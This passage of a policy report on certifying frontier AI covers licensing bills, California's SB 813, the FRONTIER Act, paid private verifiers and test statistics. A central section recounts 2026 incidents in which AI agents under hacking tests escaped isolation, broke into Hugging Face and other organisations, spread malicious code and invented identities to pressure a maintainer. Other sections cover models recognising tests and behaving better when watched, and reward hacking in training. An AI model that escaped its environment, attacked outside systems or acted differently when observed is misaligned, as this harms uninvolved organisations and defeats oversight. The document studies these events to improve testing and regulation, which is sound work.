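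Large firms can afford reviews more easily than small ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. Khan compares the compulsory tests in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that licensing would concentrate the market, so that many users would depend on a few models and be exposed to the same faults.

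Anthropic proposes exempting small companies. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This would exempt most start-ups, but also a company that had spent $900 million on research and development and earned nothing, however dangerous its model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no exemption for small firms, and its minimum fine is the same for everyone.

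Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall published weights. Sexton's principle of reversible decisions therefore cannot work once the weights are published. Khan points out that the developer also cannot see what goes wrong with downloaded copies, so incident-reporting rules would not capture those problems.

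A review before release is therefore more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill rightly treats open-source release as deployment. Users can retrain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so testers would need to examine what it can do without them. But the bill would also cover people who had nothing to do with the original release, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. The bill does not define that phrase, so a start-up that downloaded a large model and retrained it on legal contracts might have to join a classified testing programme or pay $1 million a day.

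A foreign developer could also post its weights abroad and ignore the American law. OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated models in federal agencies would give the government some influence over such a developer, but only if the developer wanted federal customers.

The replies support compulsory testing better than they support a general power to refuse release. Testing could begin with rough criteria and improve as results came in, but refusing release requires a standard that developers can know in advance and courts can check. Regulators have not yet written one for general-purpose models, except for China's pass marks for the content of chatbots' answers.

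### Prospects in Congress

As of June 2026, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not advanced since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*. Like every pending bill, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Neither sponsor faced re-election in November 2026, so both can introduce it again. It would then compete for attention with any rival proposals that their sponsors revive, including the House bill that gives reviewers 30 days, the Senate draft that would let officials block releases, and the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private verifiers.

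Congress looks unlikely to pass a law soon that lets the government refuse release. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, whose June 2026 order disclaimed any licensing requirement, could veto one that passed. The leading developers also disagree about state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI wants Congress to override them, while Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

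More money for CAISI is a more likely first step. Third Way and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, both want it to have at least $100 million a year. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due in mid-February, early in the new Congress, and may show whether Trump would accept compulsory tests.

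## Private verifiers: California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act

CAISI has too few people to examine every frontier model closely, and a larger government agency would still have to outbid the developers for staff. Some legislators would therefore let private organisations examine the models under government supervision. The theory behind this comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in the market the paper describes.

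### A market in regulation

Hadfield and Clark think that officials cannot write technical rules as fast as AI changes. Companies and standards bodies can write them faster but do not answer to voters, although some of the choices are political, such as when a hiring program treats a group unfairly. Their solution divides the work:

1. The government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
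2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and apply to the government for a licence.
3. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later.

The regulators would compete on price and efficiency but should not compete on leniency, because the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target. The prospect of profit would attract investment in better testing tools, which Hadfield and Clark doubt governments can develop themselves.

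Driverless cars suit this plan because a government could compare the accident rates of different regulators' clients. In Hadfield and Clark's harder example, developers of frontier models would have to hire a licensed company to test whether terrorists could use a model to make biological weapons. There is no annual rate of AI-assisted biological attacks to compare, so a group of experts would judge the testers' methods and decide over time how much confidence is enough. For rare catastrophes, then, the government would license methods instead of measuring outcomes, and it would still need many of the experts the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

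### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's governor signed SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026. Under the bill's first version, from March 2025, the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models and applications (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, 2025). Certification would have given developers a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

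The committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but uses it anyway, and a car kills a pedestrian. Under the defence as then written, her family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. McNerney agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the versions on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit.

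| Plan | What the developer earns | What an injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer's proposal, 2016 | Negligence instead of strict liability | Lack of reasonable care |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A complete defence | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, as amended in spring 2025 | A presumption of due care | Lack of due care, against the presumption |
| SB 813, as signed | Evidence to show the court | Whatever the ordinary law requires |

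In the earlier illustration, Scherer's certificate cut a machine maker's expected cost from $200,000 a year to $50,000. If courts would have applied negligence anyway, the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have removed almost all of that $50,000, and with it almost everything victims could still recover. Under the signed law, the maker would still expect to pay about $50,000, less any reduction from presenting a good audit in court.

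Developers may gain very little from an audit. The Consumer Attorneys of California told the committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards. An audit could also hurt the company that paid for it. The law refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result, so a victim could presumably use one that found a fault the company ignored. A cautious developer might therefore prefer not to commission one.

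### What the signed law does

By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must show that they have qualified staff and sound methods and are independent of the companies they assess. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

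The law sets no pass mark and no list of dangers to test for. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks, and the agency considers whether the verifier can assess the risks of a system "in operation". That wording suggests checks after launch, although a developer could hire a verifier earlier. Developers do not have to hire one at all. The law gives verifiers no right to see anything, so their access depends on their contracts. The law does not require a new review when a model changes.

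Verifiers must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and on changes in their funding or governance. They do not have to report on the models they have assessed, so the public may never learn that a model did badly.

Sen. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. Hadfield and Clark's market depends on requiring developers to buy verification, but California has provided only for recognising verifiers. Developers' customers or insurers might start to demand verification. BSA, a software industry group, worries that people will come to expect a state-designated verifier even where other checks would work better.

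The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits but does not set up a licensing system for the auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Virginia considered licensing verifiers but opted for a study instead.

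### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925, would require audits and license the auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no progress since the bill's referral to two House committees.

The bill grew out of the two representatives' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, every large frontier developer would have needed a licensed verifier, and the director of CAISI could have ordered extra audits. The July bill gives the power to order extra audits to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license the verifiers. It requires licensed verification only of developers that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion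 on AI development. Developers with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, by an auditor who must be competent but does not need a licence.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write three sets of rules:

- the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks;
- the licensing and oversight of verifiers;
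- the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger further duties.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on clients. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and the first such licence followed a year later, these developers would have until July 2029. The requirement would never take effect if no verifier qualified for a licence.

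A developer can release a new model without verification, as long as it has published its own report on the model's risks by the time of release. The verifier must report at least every six months, so if a company received a report in January and released a model in February, the next regular report might not appear until July.

The verifier could still learn about a model before its release, because the developer must give it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and the assessments cover models used only within the company. If the verifier finds that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial modification. A good verifier might therefore spot a danger before release, but it could not forbid the release.

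A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, so the model would pass if its benefits were $2 billion. A less popular model with the same risk and $300 million of benefits would fail. The verifier would have to estimate a model's economic value, which is outside the usual work of specialists in weapons or hacking. It would probably rely on the developer's own figures.

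After an unfavourable report, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The government sees both the report and the opinion, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. Developers that obstruct the verifier or fail to respond face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill itself does not require them to carry out the recommendations, but the Under Secretary's rules might.

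If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Developers could challenge either order in court. No other federal official could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have prevented the order that took Fable offline, because the Commerce Department had cited a different danger, foreign intelligence services exploiting the model.

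The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on frontier developers. Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill targets.

### Developers choose and pay their verifiers

Under both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its verifier, as companies do with notified bodies in the EU. The California committee warned in 2025 that verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

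Other industries have had this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuers of mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to grade them, and many securities with top grades later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings and that no government body formally supervised them. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing's own staff to certify it. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate. The Boeing case is weaker evidence about paid outsiders because the company was largely checking itself.

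A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, directly tested how payment affects auditors' reports. Esther Duflo and other economists studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

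Neither American measure assigns verifiers or pays them from a common fund. SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates but bans fees that depend on the result. It also requires them to be independent of the company's management, and the agency must write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers with conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act also bans result-based fees for its yearly audits, and it bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves most of the detail on licensed verifiers' conflicts and funding to the Under Secretary's rules.

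Verifiers still have an incentive to please their clients when result-based fees are banned. If two verifiers each charge $3 million and one has a reputation for finding problems, a developer can hire the other next year. A developer in California could also commission several audits and publish only the most favorable. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must send each report to the government at the same time as to the developer, so the developer cannot withhold a bad one.

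The FRONTIER Act also lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to check an earlier verifier's findings, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. A verifier must lose its licence if models it verified fall short, unless it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report their doubts.

But the bill also gives verifiers legal protection like that of the rating agencies. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small testing company might be unable to get insurance and so never enter the market. The bill protects verifiers so strongly, though, that a merely careless one risks little more than its licence. The protection does not cover the developers they assess.

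### Few verifiers and few customers

Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would probably leave verifiers with few customers. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence, since two developers would then have to find a replacement quickly. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the size and independence of the market.

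Qualified verifiers are also scarce. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told the California committee in 2025 that it was one of only a handful of bodies with the necessary expertise. It was still the sponsor when the bill passed, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Fathom thus promoted a law that sets the terms of entry to a market it hoped to join, which gives the agency a good reason to write its criteria with other applicants in mind. The FRONTIER Act tries to spread the available expertise by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work, for which they remain responsible.

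*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on California's earlier transparency law, concludes that the state still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. One contributor to the report has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. People also move from AI companies into evaluation, and the engineers who know a model best are often those who recently worked for its developer. SB 813 does not say how long after leaving a developer they must wait before assessing its models.

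## Running the tests in a closed environment

Notified bodies, government agencies and private verifiers all have to run an AI system to learn how it behaves, and the test itself can do harm. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, can do damage anywhere it can reach from its test environment. In the summer of 2026, agents under test broke into the computers of several organisations that had no part in the tests.

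### The order of work

Suppose a company wants a certificate for an agent that books travel, and the main worry is that the agent will buy things the customer did not ask for. A sound test would follow these steps:

1. Record the exact version under test, including the weights, standing instructions, filters and tools.
2. Isolate the test environment, and check the isolation before each evaluation.
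3. Write down the hypothesis, the definition of a failure and the pass mark.
4. Try hard to bring out everything the system can do.
5. Run tests that the developer has never seen.
6. Log everything, and watch the runs as they happen.
7. Repeat the main tests on the version that goes on sale.

The exact version matters because the software around a model can change its behaviour greatly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Testing only the bare model would therefore overstate the product's danger, but testers still need to examine the bare model to learn what somebody could do with stolen weights.

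Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside testers of its unreleased models when safeguards against hacking are reduced. The test environment has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model. Before testing, the model looks for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Testers confirm that every task has a solution, because an agent that cannot finish a task will often look for another way. The prompt tells the agent not to use the internet rather than that it has no access, since that could turn out to be false.

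For the travel agent, the hypothesis might be that it makes an unrequested purchase in fewer than one booking in 1,000. The tester has to decide in advance whether adding a seat reservation counts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) shows how much such definitions matter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse much more often, at a rate of 14.14%. Which model looks more reliable depends partly on whether gibberish counts as a failure, so a tester who decides that after seeing the results may be choosing which model looks better.

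Testers need to let a system attempt a task repeatedly to see its full ability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 tries on average, a tester who gives it five tries has a 77% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 30 tries, that chance falls to 21%. In Google's Gemini report, models get between 5 and 30 attempts at a challenge, depending on its complexity, according to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026).

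Keeping a test unseen is hard when the AI system being tested can reach the internet. During one test, some of OpenAI's agents got online, then found and read the published paper and code that described the test.

### What zero failures prove

Many safety tests end with no failures, so a certifier needs to know how high the failure rate could still be. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If the failure rate were any higher, the tester would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

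| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | Just under 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or one in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies this to a method for evaluating AI systems. The method raised no false alarms in 20 trials, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate was 13.9%. That met the 20% tolerance the researchers had set beforehand, but it would not have met a tolerance of 10%.

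By this rule, if the travel agent completes 3,000 test bookings without an unrequested purchase, the tester can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. If customers make a million bookings a year, up to 1,000 could still include an unrequested purchase. A reported failure rate of 0% is even less informative if the developer does not say how many runs it made or how it rounded. The rate could be 0.4% rounded down, which would mean 40 failures in 10,000 runs.

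*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND, applied the formula to road deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The American rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

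Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%.

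By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but in commercial service rather than before release. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because that figure combines injuries with deaths, it can't be used to answer RAND's question about deaths alone, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The result does show that measuring something more common than deaths makes a difference detectable after far fewer miles.

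Testers of language models can do something similar by counting borderline answers as well as plainly harmful ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 requests and the tester can make only 1,000 runs. The tester will see no dangerous help 99% of the time, the same result a safe model would produce. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of runs, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter judge flags more answers, which can make the test informative again.

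A certifier may also want to know how likely a system is to fail in a way nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding that probability. The tester updates the upper bound as runs accumulate and can stop testing once it falls below a chosen threshold. An ordinary bound becomes unreliable if the tester checks it repeatedly and stops at a convenient moment, but this one allows for repeated checking. The method still assumes that the test inputs resemble real use, so an AI travel agent tested on simple return flights could meet the threshold and then fail on a trip with four stops.

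All these calculations also depend on whether the runs are independent. If agents in different runs can share information, 300 runs may provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running difficult hacking tests on several models with reduced safeguards. It intended the agents to have no internet access, but they got around the isolation through previously unknown weaknesses and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. While looking for answers to their tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

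OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were working in an environment connected with Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt said internet access was off, but it was on because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one run, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

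Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 10,000 randomly chosen logs would have had a 64% chance of missing all six.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios.

The third detailed account comes from UK AISI, which ran a hacking test 122 times on seven models in late July, with internet access deliberately left on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

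By these figures, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. Neither share is a reliable estimate, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

| Test | Internet access | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden, but the agents got through | A security alert on 19 July, after the break-in |
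| Anthropic and Irregular | Forbidden, but open by mistake | A review of old logs, months after the earliest case |
| UK AISI | Allowed | General security monitoring, about three days after the behaviour began |

Only OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that was in place. Checking the network settings before the test would probably have prevented Anthropic's three incidents, and better isolation technology would not have helped.

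All three accounts involve tasks that the agents could not complete as intended. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the models turned to real websites after failing to reach the fictional target. Some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. A certifier can easily check that each task has a solution, but this would not remove the problem, since UK AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

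Training may have contributed too. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting answers by unintended means. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked systems it had no permission to touch, and did so more than the comparison models. A certifier should therefore treat an escape attempt as a result and include it in the report on the system, even if the test was measuring something else.

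OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A team saw agents using the message board in late May, and when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes both warnings. A certifying agency should set the scope of its own investigations.

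All three organisations have since changed their procedures. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under its new rules. It has also built a filter that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect. UK AISI will allow internet access only where the tester can justify it and add monitoring that can stop a run.

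OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after studying the incident, so it may be optimistic. Such monitoring also works only while a model writes down what it is really doing. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because such training can teach a model to hide its thinking.

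### The rules of 2016 and present agents

One of the testing restrictions Scherer suggested, a ban on networked computers, is both too strict and insufficient for a modern agent. Without access to websites, a tester could learn whether the travel agent understands a request but not whether a fraudulent airline page would fool it. With full access, the agent could spend real money on tickets. A ban can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though the company had forbidden internet access.

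A better rule would regulate what the agent can reach. The tester could build copies of travel sites inside the environment, or allow connections to a short list of real addresses. UK AISI is adding such controls to its simulated networks. Anthropic accepts that some tests need the internet, but first wants to determine whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its declared scope.

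Scherer's suggested ban on testing systems that can handle physical objects is too narrow, because an agent can also act through people. The agent in the British test had no robot arm, but it sent messages and files to strangers to try to get them to run its code. A modern version of the rule would forbid agents from contacting anyone outside the test.

Scherer also suggested limits on computing power, which still make some sense. OpenAI says that agents using extremely high reasoning effort were the main cause of the July incident, so a lower limit might have prevented much of it. But a lower limit would also have kept the tester from seeing what the models could do, and a determined attacker might pay for more computing power than the tester allowed. The tester could instead raise the limit in steps and read the logs before each increase.

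### When a model recognises the test

A closed environment seldom looks exactly like ordinary use, and a model may detect the difference. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and showed that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance.

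Testers can measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested in several ways. They can ask the model whether a conversation looks like a test, or count how often its written reasoning mentions one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such mentions extremely rare in its own tests, but treats the count as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. With white-box access, testers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. However, a probe may be responding to the format of test prompts rather than to recognition.

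It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link mentions of a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores. That is only a correlation, but Anthropic has also intervened directly. When it altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress mentions of being tested, the model became, in some cases, more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effects of such interventions differed in size and even direction between models. In another study, adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A certifier therefore has to measure the effect for each model instead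 of applying a standard correction.

If a model misbehaved in 2% of real situations but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised three tests in four, testers would measure a failure rate of about 0.5%. The model would have a 22% chance of completing 300 test runs with no failures, compared with 0.2% if it never recognised a test. Running more tests would not correct the error, because the measured rate would settle at 0.5% rather than 2%.

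*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues formally that if a model recognises every test and follows a single plan to behave well, further runs reveal almost nothing. Everything the tester observes then results from the model's one decision about how to behave, so the observations together cannot contain more information than that decision does.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, or suppress the model's internal recognition that it is being tested and run the test again. They can also compare test results with logs of real use after release. Suppressing recognition requires access to the model's internal activity. Officials who question a chatbot through a user account, as in China, do not have that access.

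Evaluators should sometimes give no verdict. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable. A certification law should allow for this outcome and state what happens next. Under OpenAI's plan, for example, a developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, so a model could be released because CAISI had unreliable results and needed more time.

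Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake, in which models took reality for a test. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its malicious code would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on, while an internal research model stopped once it realised this. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents still suggest that telling a model "this is only a simulation" is a poor safety measure, because the model may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

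### Simulated and real settings

Simulation lets testers watch a model do things that nobody could permit on real systems. In Anthropic's experiment with the deliberately mistrained model, a second language model simulated every computer and website, and the mistrained model attacked simulated companies without harming anyone. Failing such a test is strong evidence against certification.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the simulated website may respond in ways that a real one would not, and the model may recognise the simulation. EU vehicle rules address the first problem by requiring makers to compare simulated runs with real ones and by not allowing approval based on simulation alone. Certifiers of agents could apply both requirements by running thousands of simulated bookings, then a few hundred on real travel sites with a small spending limit and a person approving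 each payment, and checking whether the agent behaves the same way in both.

The final stage is not worth the risk for the most dangerous abilities. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network by testing it on a copy. The copy may omit details that would have helped or hindered the model, so the tester should widen the safety margin. Even fictional settings need care. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the invented company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real website.

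### Who should pay for harm during a test

The 2026 incidents are a reason to keep companies liable for damage during tests, as the EU's sandboxes do, rather than exempt them from strict liability, as Scherer proposed. His exemption is based on the assumption that a test conducted under the rules will stay inside its environment, so outsiders will seldom need compensation. Hugging Face was an outsider that needed protection, and it had not agreed to any of the risks.

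Under Scherer's rule, Anthropic would probably have lost the exemption, because its test environment was online by mistake. OpenAI's case would be harder, because if its isolation had met the agency's rules and the agents had still found an unknown weakness, Hugging Face would have had to prove negligence. The warnings in May and June might have been enough to prove it, but a victim would first have to obtain the company's internal records. State officials have begun to ask for such records. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios.

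Strict liability for any harm outside the test environment would spare victims from having to find out who was at fault. It would also put the cost on the organisations that can prevent the harm, since the developer decides which safeguards to remove and the tester controls the network and the tasks. An outsider cannot know which of them made the mistake, so both should be liable for the full amount and divide it between themselves by contract. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible but gives the injured companies no legal right. Where a public body chooses the settings, as UK AISI did, its government should pay.

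The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage thorough testing. A developer that never gave its agent a hard test would have nothing to pay for, and a small testing company might be unable to buy insurance. The loss of hard tests is a serious problem only where testing is optional. A developer that needs a certificate to sell, or faces heavier liability without one, has to test anyway. The insurance problem is a reason for developers to cover their testers' losses by contract, which would also encourage developers to check a tester's network settings before the first run.

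## The criteria: physical harm, goal specification and human control

Scherer suggested that certifiers measure the risk of physical harm, goal alignment and mechanisms for human control. To make any of these testable, an agency would have to define what counts as a failure and how many failures are allowed over a given amount of use.

### Harm that testers can count

Physical harm is easiest to test when the system causes it directly, because a regulator has to assume more when the event it measures is further from the injury. The EU's rule for driverless vehicles specifies both the harm and its rate, with an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. For Paige Prostate, the FDA looked at an event that comes before any injury, a cancer that the software missed on a slide, and then had to consider how many of those misses would matter to patients.

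A criterion limited to physical damage would also miss much of the harm that software does. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* considers whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a "serious incident" under the Act's definition for AI systems. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law, and "harm to property" appears to mean harm to physical objects, so on this reading nobody had a duty to report the attack. LawAI adds that the Commission has recognised the mismatch in its guidelines on general-purpose models. A certifier who copied the narrower definition for AI systems could pass an agent that steals a company's private files but causes no physical damage.

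### Harm through a user's acts

A chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent cause physical harm only if someone follows them. The harm depends on how many users want to do damage, how much the model helps them, how often the safeguards stop them, and how much damage a successful attack does. Nobody knows before release how many users will be malicious, so testers measure the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards as substitutes for measuring harm.

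Developers' safety frameworks do the same. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, and a developer whose model reaches it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
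- Given only a general aim, it can invent a new way of attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In case Astra had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials run by experts, it also took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the threshold and began releasing it two days later.

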